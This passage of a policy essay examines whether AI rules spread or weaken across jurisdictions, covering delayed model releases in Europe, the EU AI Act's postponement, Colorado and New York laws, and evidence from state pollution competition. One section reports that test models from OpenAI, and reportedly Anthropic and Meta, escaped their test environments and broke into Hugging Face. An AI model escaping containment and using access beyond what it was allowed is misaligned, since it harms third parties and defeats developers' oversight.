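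GovAI offers two explanations for the fall. Developers have turned from research organisations into businesses, with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere, and European regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to language models. In the earlier model, these changes correspond to a rise in R and a fall in K. A drop in Meta's share of the releases could also have lowered the average, even if no company changed its behaviour.

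### Why privacy law appears as the main cause

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. It seems to have counted a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases are in neither group.

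Public sources include companies' own explanations, and a company short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator. Even if a third of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause in more than half of the cases.

Most of the regulatory cases seem to involve data protection law, especially limits on training with personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data, and for years developers didn't know which basis, if any, regulators would accept for training on millions of people's photographs and posts. Britain kept almost the same law after leaving the EU, yet developers delayed fewer models there. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply. For AI releases, the conduct of regulators appears to matter more than the text of the law, whereas foreign investors seemed to respond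 more to written climate policy than to its enforcement.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any model. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned this could change once regulators enforce the Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied for only the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Companies had little reason to withhold a model over a rule that could not yet be enforced, so the finding can't be used to predict what an enforced Act will do.

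The data also can't show how often developers make one version rather than two, because GovAI compared release dates and not the models themselves. If a company launched a model everywhere on the same day, the count would include no delay, even if the company had switched off a feature for Europeans or made the model safer for everyone to satisfy the EU. The figures measure withholding by four companies, and they give a short delay the same weight as a permanent absence.

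### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority said OpenAI had unlawfully collected personal data and had no way of checking users' ages. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) calls this the first known case of a government order blocking the chatbot.

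OpenAI restored the service about a month later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Earlier that week, it had also given users everywhere a way to turn off their chat history. OpenAI said it had been working on that feature for months and had not introduced it because of Italy, so the change may not be an example of the Brussels effect, even though it came within weeks of the Italian order.

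### Meta's Llama models

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, subject to a licence. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator, it paused plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The next month it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed unpredictable European regulators and said the problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in Britain.

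Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions but let them use the text-only ones. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 could handle images, and Meta barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using any of them.

Meta withheld Llama 4 from European developers but let Europeans use products built on it. A software company in Berlin could not build an app with the model, while a competitor in Boston could build one and sell it to Germans. This policy put European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the technology out of Europe.

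### Apple's AI features

Apple's delays had a different legal cause, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, to EU users that year. It argued that opening the features to other companies could put users' privacy and security at risk.

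The Act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so Apple Intelligence became available on Macs in the EU in October 2024, while European iPhone owners waited until the following spring. Apple could offer a feature on one device and withhold it from the same customers on another when the law treated them differently.

Apple isn't one of the four companies in GovAI's data, and its delays mainly involved device features. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies cite the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection rules, depending on the product. Privacy law might therefore account for a smaller share of delays in a count that included phones and apps.

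### The limits on Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the country's privacy regulator opened another on 3 February, according to Heywood and Znaty, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

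In mid-January, X announced two main restrictions on Grok, one worldwide and one local. It said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block users from generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only where such images are illegal. Reporters soon found that the separate Grok app would still make such images.

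Blocking users by location is cheap, because the company only has to check roughly where a user is connecting from. But it protects people badly in this case, because it doesn't take into account who is in the image. A British law can stop a user in Leeds from making a fake image of a British woman, but a user in another country can still make it and post it where her friends and colleagues will see it.

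### Caution or pressure

Companies usually say they withhold products because they can't be sure of complying. Critics suspect that some are punishing Europeans to get the law changed. When Apple announced its delay, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called it an open admission that the features would shut out competitors.

Both motives make financial sense. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so its largest possible fine was about $6.6 billion, and a 1% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $66 million. A cautious company could reasonably wait for guidance.

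A developer might also withhold a product to press for looser rules. Suppose it would earn $100 million a year in Europe and holds the product back for six months, losing $50 million. If a looser rule would save it $40 million a year for ten years, the delay is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of getting that rule by more than 12.5 percentage points. Meta gives its Llama models away, so withholding them cost it little revenue. This may help explain why it withheld models more often than the other developers, whatever its motive.

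There is some direct evidence of lobbying. In September 2024, the month it released Llama 3.2, Meta organised an open letter from dozens of companies and researchers calling for clearer European rules on AI training. A year later, Apple called for the repeal of the Digital Markets Act and pointed to the features it had delayed. Both companies used their delays as arguments, though that doesn't prove they delayed releases for that purpose.

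Later events give better evidence of why a company withheld a product. A cautious company is likely to release it once regulators explain the rules, even if the rules stay the same, while a company applying pressure is likely to hold out until the law changes or it gives up hope of a change.

Firms seem to have delayed AI products in Europe more out of caution than because the law prohibited them. European privacy regulators issued a joint opinion on AI models in December 2024. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU the following March, and in May it began training on Europeans' public posts after giving them a way to object, all without any change to the GDPR. Apple Intelligence also reached European iPhones without any change to the Digital Markets Act. Caution also better explains why GovAI found that delays had generally fallen and were less common in Britain, which has a law nearly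 identical to the GDPR.

Other facts fit it less well. Meta still excluded Europeans from Llama 4 in April 2025, four months after the regulators' opinion. In September 2025 Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, more than a year after announcing the delay. Each company may have had unresolved legal problems, but neither gave enough detail for outsiders to check.

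On balance, caution explains more of the delays, which companies then use politically. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute that policymakers should take such delays into account when designing AI rules. They should, but treating every delay as evidence that a rule is too strict would give companies another reason to delay.

### After the AI Act became enforceable

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. One rule requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A developer can't easily confine this benefit to Europe, because anyone in the world can read the summary. D is therefore very high, and V is low unless the summary reveals something valuable.

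Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked which companies had complied. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that summaries were missing for some of the most recent models. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers accept that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna, though they intend to treat such models as separate. If the other gaps are breaches, the companies concerned have released their models without fully complying, an option that Lancieri and colleagues call evasion. What those companies do next will depend on how likely they think the Commission is to act.

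Safety testing may have a more important worldwide effect. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they follow the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to assess them before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They carry out most of this work on the model itself, so customers in Brazil or the United States get the same tested model as customers in France, much as Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

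But it is hard to say how much of this testing the EU caused. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and several rivals soon did the same. California's SB 53 now also requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Better evidence of the EU's influence would be a specific safeguard that developers added to meet the European code, that no other law required, and that they kept for users everywhere.

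## Do governments weaken their rules or copy stricter ones?

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules in response to one another. A government that repeals an AI law because the law never worked is not part of such a race. Researchers have looked for these reactions in decades of data on pollution rules. AI laws are too few and too new for the same statistical analysis, but the pollution studies show which signs to look for.

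### How to detect a race

Suppose we score how strict each state's rules are, and describe the score like this:

state's stringency = a + ρ × (average stringency of its competitors)

Here a stands for factors within the state, such as its income, politics and mix of industries, and ρ measures how closely the state follows its competitors, which are often its neighbours. If ρ is zero, states ignore one another. If ρ is 0.5, a state loosens its rules by half a point when its competitors loosen theirs by one point.

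Each state's reaction can prompt a further reaction from the other. Suppose there are two states, ρ is 0.5, and one state loosens its rules by a point for reasons of its own. The other follows by 0.5, which leads the first to loosen by another 0.25, and so on. The steps keep shrinking, and the first state ends up about 1.33 points laxer and the other about 0.67. Governments can therefore undercut each other and still be far from having no rules. They would keep loosening until no rules were left only if ρ were 1 or more.

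A positive ρ could also mean that states are copying each other's new protections. To tell the difference, researchers estimate a state's responses to stricter and laxer competitors separately. In a race to the bottom, a state responds to laxer competitors, which might take its factories, and ignores stricter ones. In a race to the top, it does the opposite.

Finding the expected pattern doesn't prove that a government fears losing business. Voters may judge their governor by what the state next door does, which economists call yardstick competition. Pollution may blow across the border and change what each state needs to do. States may also all be reacting to the same recession. Because neighbours influence each other, a simple correlation between them exaggerates how much either one follows the other.

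### Fifty states under one federal law

The economists Fredriksson and Millimet found little sign that California led other states, but their 2002 companion study found that states do respond to one another. It used data on 48 states from 1977 to 1994. One of its measures compared what a state's factories spent on pollution control with what would be expected from its mix of industries. States followed their immediate neighbours within two years and more distant states within five. But each state responded only to states that had been stricter than it was at the start, which looks like a race to the top.

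Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, counted how often each state enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000, rather than measuring what factories spent. States clearly reacted to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, whether those states were stricter or laxer.

In a 2006 study of surface mining, the political scientist Neal Woods found that states cut back enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors but didn't increase it when they were laxer. He and Konisky later analyzed 35 years of data together. Their paper, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, reports strong evidence of this race-to-the-bottom pattern for both mining and air pollution. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

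| Study of American states | What it measures | Do states follow laxer competitors? | Do they follow stricter ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002 | Factories' spending on pollution control, 1977–1994 | No | Yes |
| Woods, 2006 | Enforcement of mining rules, 1987–1999 | Yes | No |
| Konisky, 2007 | Enforcement of air, water and waste laws, 1985–2000 | Yes | Yes |
| Konisky and Woods | Enforcement of mining and air pollution rules, 35 years | Yes | Less or not at all |

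I give the newest study the most weight on enforcement because it covers the longest period. It is compatible with the 2002 result, which concerns factories' spending rather than officials' inspections. A state can't openly set standards below the federal minimum, but it can please industry by sending fewer inspectors, and few voters will notice. Factories' spending may still keep rising because Congress has tightened the federal rules.

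Some states have also passed "no more stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from going further than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, Woods (2021) found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

Officials' accounts suggest that they worry about losing industry, even though most firms barely respond to pollution rules. In 2005, Konisky surveyed 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own state's. Almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry was fairly or very important in discouraging stricter standards. Yet the respondents ranked environmental rules below transport, labour, taxes and access to customers in firms' decisions about where to locate.

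In theory, some governments are more likely than others to give in when companies threaten to leave. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, draws on an argument that a government gives in when the threat is believable, losing the companies would hurt, and voters won't punish it for giving in. He expected small, slow-growing states with mobile or dirty industries to follow their competitors most closely. Of these traits, only size made a difference, and the evidence for that was modest.

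### Rising standards in Europe

A race to weaken rules should be easier to start between countries, because no federal government sets a minimum for them. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) tested three reasons why countries' environmental policies might become more alike: international agreements, the exchange of ideas between governments, and competition for business. It compared 24 industrialised countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2000. Policies became much more similar, mainly because of international agreements and to a lesser extent the exchange of ideas, while competition seemed to play no part.

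In a later article covering 1970 to 2005, Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) found a clear race to the top. When countries competed closely, their governments looked for common international standards instead of undercutting one another.

That is encouraging, but many of these countries belonged to the EU or were preparing to join it. EU law sets minimum standards for all members, so these governments already had the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. No body can set binding minimum standards for AI across the United States, China and Europe.

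Rising standards can also hide the effect of competition. If a country would have raised its standard from 4 to 8 without rivals, but stops at 6 because it fears losing factories, a researcher will see an improvement of two points and miss the two that competition prevented. The same problem affects AI, where many governments are writing their first rules and almost any law is stricter than none.

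### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (HaystackID, *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the main duties on high-risk systems would have begun.

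| Part of the Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |

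The European Union's delay is the clearest case of a government weakening its AI rules. Lawmakers say in the preamble to the amending regulation that the delay was needed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* offers independent support, reporting that the Commission missed two deadlines for explaining which systems count as high-risk and that several member states hadn't named an enforcement body.

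Late standards would explain a delay, but not why the regulation also weakens some duties permanently. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take steps to help them learn. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some systems from the high-risk category. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, with the new dates as a final deadline. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

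The other official reason was competitiveness. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in a statement that appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council traced the wider campaign to simplify EU law to two 2024 reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

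Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, came closest to saying that companies would relocate. According to ComplexDiscovery, she argued that simpler rules would keep technology companies building and staying in Europe. But the high-risk duties apply to anyone who sells in the Union, so the delay gives an American seller the same relief as a French one. The delay might help keep start-ups that would otherwise find their first customers elsewhere. For larger companies, the worry was probably that European businesses would fall behind while they dealt with paperwork, not that they would move to another country.

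In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms, including Airbus, also lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused that month but proposed its own delay in November.

Pressure from the United States is harder to assess. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, describes how the Trump administration accused the EU of discriminating against American technology companies and banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States. Both happened in December 2025, after the Commission had proposed the delay, and the complaints were mainly about other laws. But President Trump had threatened tariffs over digital rules that August, so trade pressure may still have influenced the proposal.

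In the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, researchers at three European universities call the changes to the EU's AI Act a "partial retreat" and blame the Act's design. They argue that its rules are so heavy that repealing parts of them is easier than adjusting them. If they are right, the EU might have retreated even without other countries competing for its AI companies.

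The same regulation, though written to help business, also tightened the rules by banning apps that undress people in photographs. Providers of systems with other purposes must also take reasonable steps to prevent such images. Lawmakers added the ban in response to the Grok scandal. Michael McNamara, Parliament's other lead negotiator, called it a key part of what Parliament had wanted, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

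Funcas argues that the EU damages its credibility by announcing strict rules and then delaying them, so other governments may choose a different model. That would weaken the de jure Brussels effect even if no country deliberately undercut Europe.

### Colorado's retreat

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it might hurt the state's technology industry, and he asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

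In August 2025, after talks between technology companies and consumer groups broke down, the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision and letting them challenge the result.

Colorado fits the race-to-the-bottom pattern better than the EU does. Its rules were stricter than its competitors', other states declined to follow, and it loosened its rules to bring them closer to theirs. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, saying it would discourage new jobs and investment. Colorado's economy is roughly an eighth the size of California's, which fits Konisky's tentative finding about smaller states.

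But local businesses had reasons to oppose the law that had nothing to do with moving. A hospital or bank in Denver that uses AI to screen job applicants would have had to assess the software every year, and it can't move to another state without leaving its patients or customers behind. The AI developer xAI also sued the state over the law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department took the company's side. These pressures could have led Colorado to retreat from the law even if no employer had threatened to leave.

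### Washington against the states

The Justice Department's involvement was part of a longer federal effort to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome rules. In the order he criticised Colorado's law by name. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national law that would override many of the states' rules.

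The federal government isn't competing with Colorado for AI companies, so this campaign isn't a race between states. Its supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American developers and help China, which is an argument about competition between countries. But a race to the bottom requires a rival with laxer rules, and China has strict controls on AI, even if they serve different purposes.

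Override would have a similar effect to the "no more stringent" laws, except that those laws only stop a state from exceeding a federal standard that already exists. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight governments' policies as of August 2026, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that the states supply many of its binding rules. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, it would lower the standard everywhere at once, and the states would have no chance to compete.

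### New York copies California

New York enacted a law on frontier models despite the threat from Washington. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order and said it built on California's SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes many of the same measures.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
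| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Written safety framework | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, sent to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation of models | Not required | Not required | Usually expected |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

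New York's AI bill became weaker when Governor Hochul had lawmakers replace much of it with wording from California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The final law drops that ban and cuts the fines, though it keeps a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

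A statistical test would count New York as following a stricter state, because it went from having no law to having one like California's. But California's example also gave Governor Hochul a reason to accept a weaker law than her legislature had approved. Fear of losing AI companies explains little of that weakening, since the law covers models used in New York wherever their developers are based. Lobbying by technology companies and a wish for the same rules in both states explain it better.

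It is much less clear that California copied Europe. Senator Wiener added the main safety requirements to SB 53 on 9 July 2025, and the Commission published the final code the next day. Drafts of the code had been public for months, so some influence is possible. But Wiener based his changes on a report by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047.

All three texts also draw on an older common source, the safety frameworks that some companies were already publishing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one. Lawmakers then made this voluntary practice mandatory. The rules spread so easily partly because the largest developers had already done most of the work needed to comply. Their spread is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would copy a rule that companies disliked.

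In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any developer that had signed the EU code as complying with California's requirements. SB 53 doesn't do this, but requests like this are one way European rules could influence American ones without any lawmaker copying them.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets extra requirements for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, such as those that make decisions about loans or medical care. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its AI laws, and Korea is the best example so far.

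The Korean version is much milder. It bans no uses of AI, and the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The rules on the most powerful models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that the Biden administration introduced in a 2023 executive order and California later adopted. Korea took the law's structure mainly from Europe and this threshold from the United States, and added measures to support its own AI industry.

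Korea may have kept its fines low because it feared discouraging its AI industry. But it had no comparable AI law before, so the new law still made its rules stricter, though they remain much weaker than Europe's. A government can copy stricter rules in a weaker form, and a count of countries with AI laws would show only that it had copied them.

Japan, a close trading partner of the EU, has also declined to copy the EU's AI rules. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies.

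### Developers ask for stricter rules

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law the company had opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the request to an incident in late July that the law didn't require OpenAI to report. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. The public learned about OpenAI's incident only because the company chose to reveal it.

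OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defines these incidents narrowly, requiring that a model be capable of getting past another organisation's security and compromising confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might leave out a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

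Anthropic went further in a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, after he signed an order in September setting up a group to suggest stronger safety laws within two months. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's proposal that independent evaluators report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Auditors would work inside the largest developers, which would pay for them through a state-run fund so that no auditor would depend directly on the company under review.

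OpenAI sent proposals five days later. It supported auditors inside companies and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block models. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, which contained similar requirements, and warned that companies might leave, so a developer's prediction about which rules would drive it away can evidently change within two years.

The July incidents are the most obvious cause of OpenAI's request, but companies had already begun to want clearer rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, executives at frontier developers complained that the Trump administration's case-by-case restrictions were more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. A published law is easier to plan for than an order that arrives without warning. Developers that already intend to monitor their models and hire auditors also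 gain if the law makes their rivals pay for the same work, a motive Vogel described among carmakers.

California hasn't yet turned these requests into law, but they make it harder for a governor to believe that moderately stricter rules would drive the leading developers away.

### Whether this is a race

In a race to the bottom in AI, one government would loosen a rule or refuse to adopt it. A stricter government would then loosen the same kind of rule because it feared losing AI business to the first. The first would respond by loosening its rules further, or a third would join in. The fear would make little sense unless companies could escape the rule by moving.

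| | EU delay | Colorado's new law | New York's weaker bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a competitor have laxer rules? | Yes, the United States after January 2025 | Yes, most other states | Yes, California's law was weaker than the bill |
| Did officials publicly worry about losing business? | Yes | Yes | Not mainly |
| Could companies escape the rule by moving? | Only by giving up European sales | Mostly not | Mostly not |
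| Did a competitor then loosen further? | No, the United States became stricter in 2026 | No clear case | No, California is considering stronger rules |

The EU and Colorado went through the early steps, and fear of losing business was probably part of why both weakened their rules. But no competitor has responded to either by loosening its own rules again. In the earlier model, ρ may be above zero for laxer competitors, but nothing so far suggests it is close to 1.

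The two retreats mainly affect rules on local harms, such as unfair hiring software. Rules on frontier models, whose dangers cross borders, have stayed in place or become stricter. The theory predicted the reverse, since a government that bears only part of the harm should be quicker to undercut its neighbours. Cost is a likely reason for the difference. High-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, and those businesses have voters and lobbyists in every district. Frontier rules affect a handful of rich companies, which already do most of what the laws require. The July break-ins also gave governments a reason to tighten frontier rules, and they have had no similar reason to tighten rules on hiring software.

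Governments could also be competing through enforcement, which is harder to see than changes to the law. American states competed more through inspections than through the text of their laws. An EU country that is slow to name or fund an AI regulator may be offering companies a similar advantage, or it may just be disorganised. Comparing the number of investigations in each country over several years would help show which.

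So far, no government has adopted a frontier AI rule expensive enough for developers that other governments would benefit from offering weaker ones. A power to halt a model's development, like the one Anthropic proposed, could cost a developer far more than publishing a safety framework does. If California adopted such a power, Texas and other states would have their first real chance to benefit from refusing to copy a rule.

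## Can a rule be written so that leaving does not escape it?

If California gained the power to halt dangerous models, Texas could benefit from not adopting the same power only if developers could escape California's by moving to Texas. Whether they could depends on the rule's connecting factor, the fact that brings conduct under a particular law. Developers could escape a rule on models trained in California by moving to Austin, but moving would not exempt them from a rule on models offered to Californians.

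### Four ways to tie a developer to a rule

| Connecting factor | What defeats it | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place of development | Training in another country | Inspection of laboratories and data centres at home |
| Place of sale or use | Giving up the market, or using the model only inside the company, abroad | Knowledge of what is on sale, and a way to block it or collect fines |
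| Nationality or ownership | A new foreign parent company, or a new firm with foreign owners | Records of who owns and pays for a project, and usually help from the host country |
| Supply of chips and cloud computing | Renting or smuggling chips, or finding another supplier | Tracking of chips after sale, and checks by cloud companies on their customers |

A rule that applies where AI is developed is simple to enforce, because inspectors can visit the site, but it is also the simplest to escape. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would stop construction of new data centres until lawmakers pass safeguards against the dangers of AI. On its own, a ban on building in Virginia gives a company a reason to build in Canada.

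A rule based on nationality still applies to people and companies that move abroad. American law on biological weapons, for instance, covers offences that US nationals commit in other countries. But a company can change its nationality more easily than a person can. After American firms began moving their legal headquarters to low-tax countries, Congress passed a rule in 2004 to limit the practice. It treats the new foreign parent as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders still own at least 80% of the company and it does little business in its new home. An AI law could use the same test, but that test would not cover a new company that foreign investors set up abroad, even if it hired the American firm's engineers.

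A strict country can affect a developer that has no customers or owners there by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. The United States already applies its export rules to some chips made abroad with American technology. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026), a bill introduced in April, proposes further limits for "covered high-risk actors". The existing rules mostly restrict where chips go, not who uses them, so Chinese companies have been able to train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Closing that gap would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large training runs. Control over chips will also matter less as more countries learn to make good ones.

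The United States could use all four connecting factors, since it has most of the leading developers, a large market and considerable power over chips. The EU has a large market but few frontier developers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the EU's AI law relies on where AI is sold and used.

### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act covers systems sold in the European Union and some that stay abroad. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign firm to recruit staff. If the foreign firm uses AI to do this, its system must comply, because the European company uses the results. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running a system in another country.

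It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises this question because of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in that attack. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying them for its own use in the Union, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo argues that internal use can still meet this condition. To do useful work, a model usually has to be built into a larger system with tools, data and permission to act. The Act's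 preamble treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. A model that helps the developer's own staff write code could therefore count as being on the market. The Commission's guidelines also list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

But the same part of the preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes", as long as they aren't essential to a product or service for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, as well as systems built solely for scientific research.

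Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. The exemption would then cover a model that researchers train with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it, but not a system that makes a company's chips run more efficiently so that the company can train better models. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurred, since a general discovery can end up in the next product, and some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

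Even if the courts accept Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only if the developer uses the system or its output in the Union. It would cover a Californian laboratory that lets its Paris staff use an internal coding agent, for example. But the laboratory could then cut its Paris office off from the agent and its results, keep using the agent in California, and lose no European customers. This reading therefore gives the EU little control over a developer determined to keep its most dangerous work out of Europe.

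The EU AI Act is more useful for models that developers later sell in the EU. It requires developers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and under today's rules the European Commission could ask how a developer had managed the risks during such a period. A model that is never released is harder for Europe to regulate. California is in a better position to do so, and its SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

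### What the Commission can do to a developer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, through an API or by asking for the source code. It can require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale in the Union, or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which is up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

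A developer with no European offices or customers could ignore both a fine and an order to withdraw its model. The Act requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the Union before they supply a general-purpose model there, which gives officials a contact but doesn't guarantee that they can collect a fine. The Commission also can't send inspectors to stop a training run in Texas.

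### Whether the proposed American ban covers work abroad

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Schlangen (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, explains that the bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

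A rule like this gives developers a very strong reason to move. According to Schlangen, the sponsors say today's models have some of the banned traits, so a frontier developer could not comply and stay in the same business.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, doesn't say whether an American company could lawfully do the banned work in another country. The bill would punish people who violate or try to circumvent the ban with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty." For development abroad, it relies on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls.

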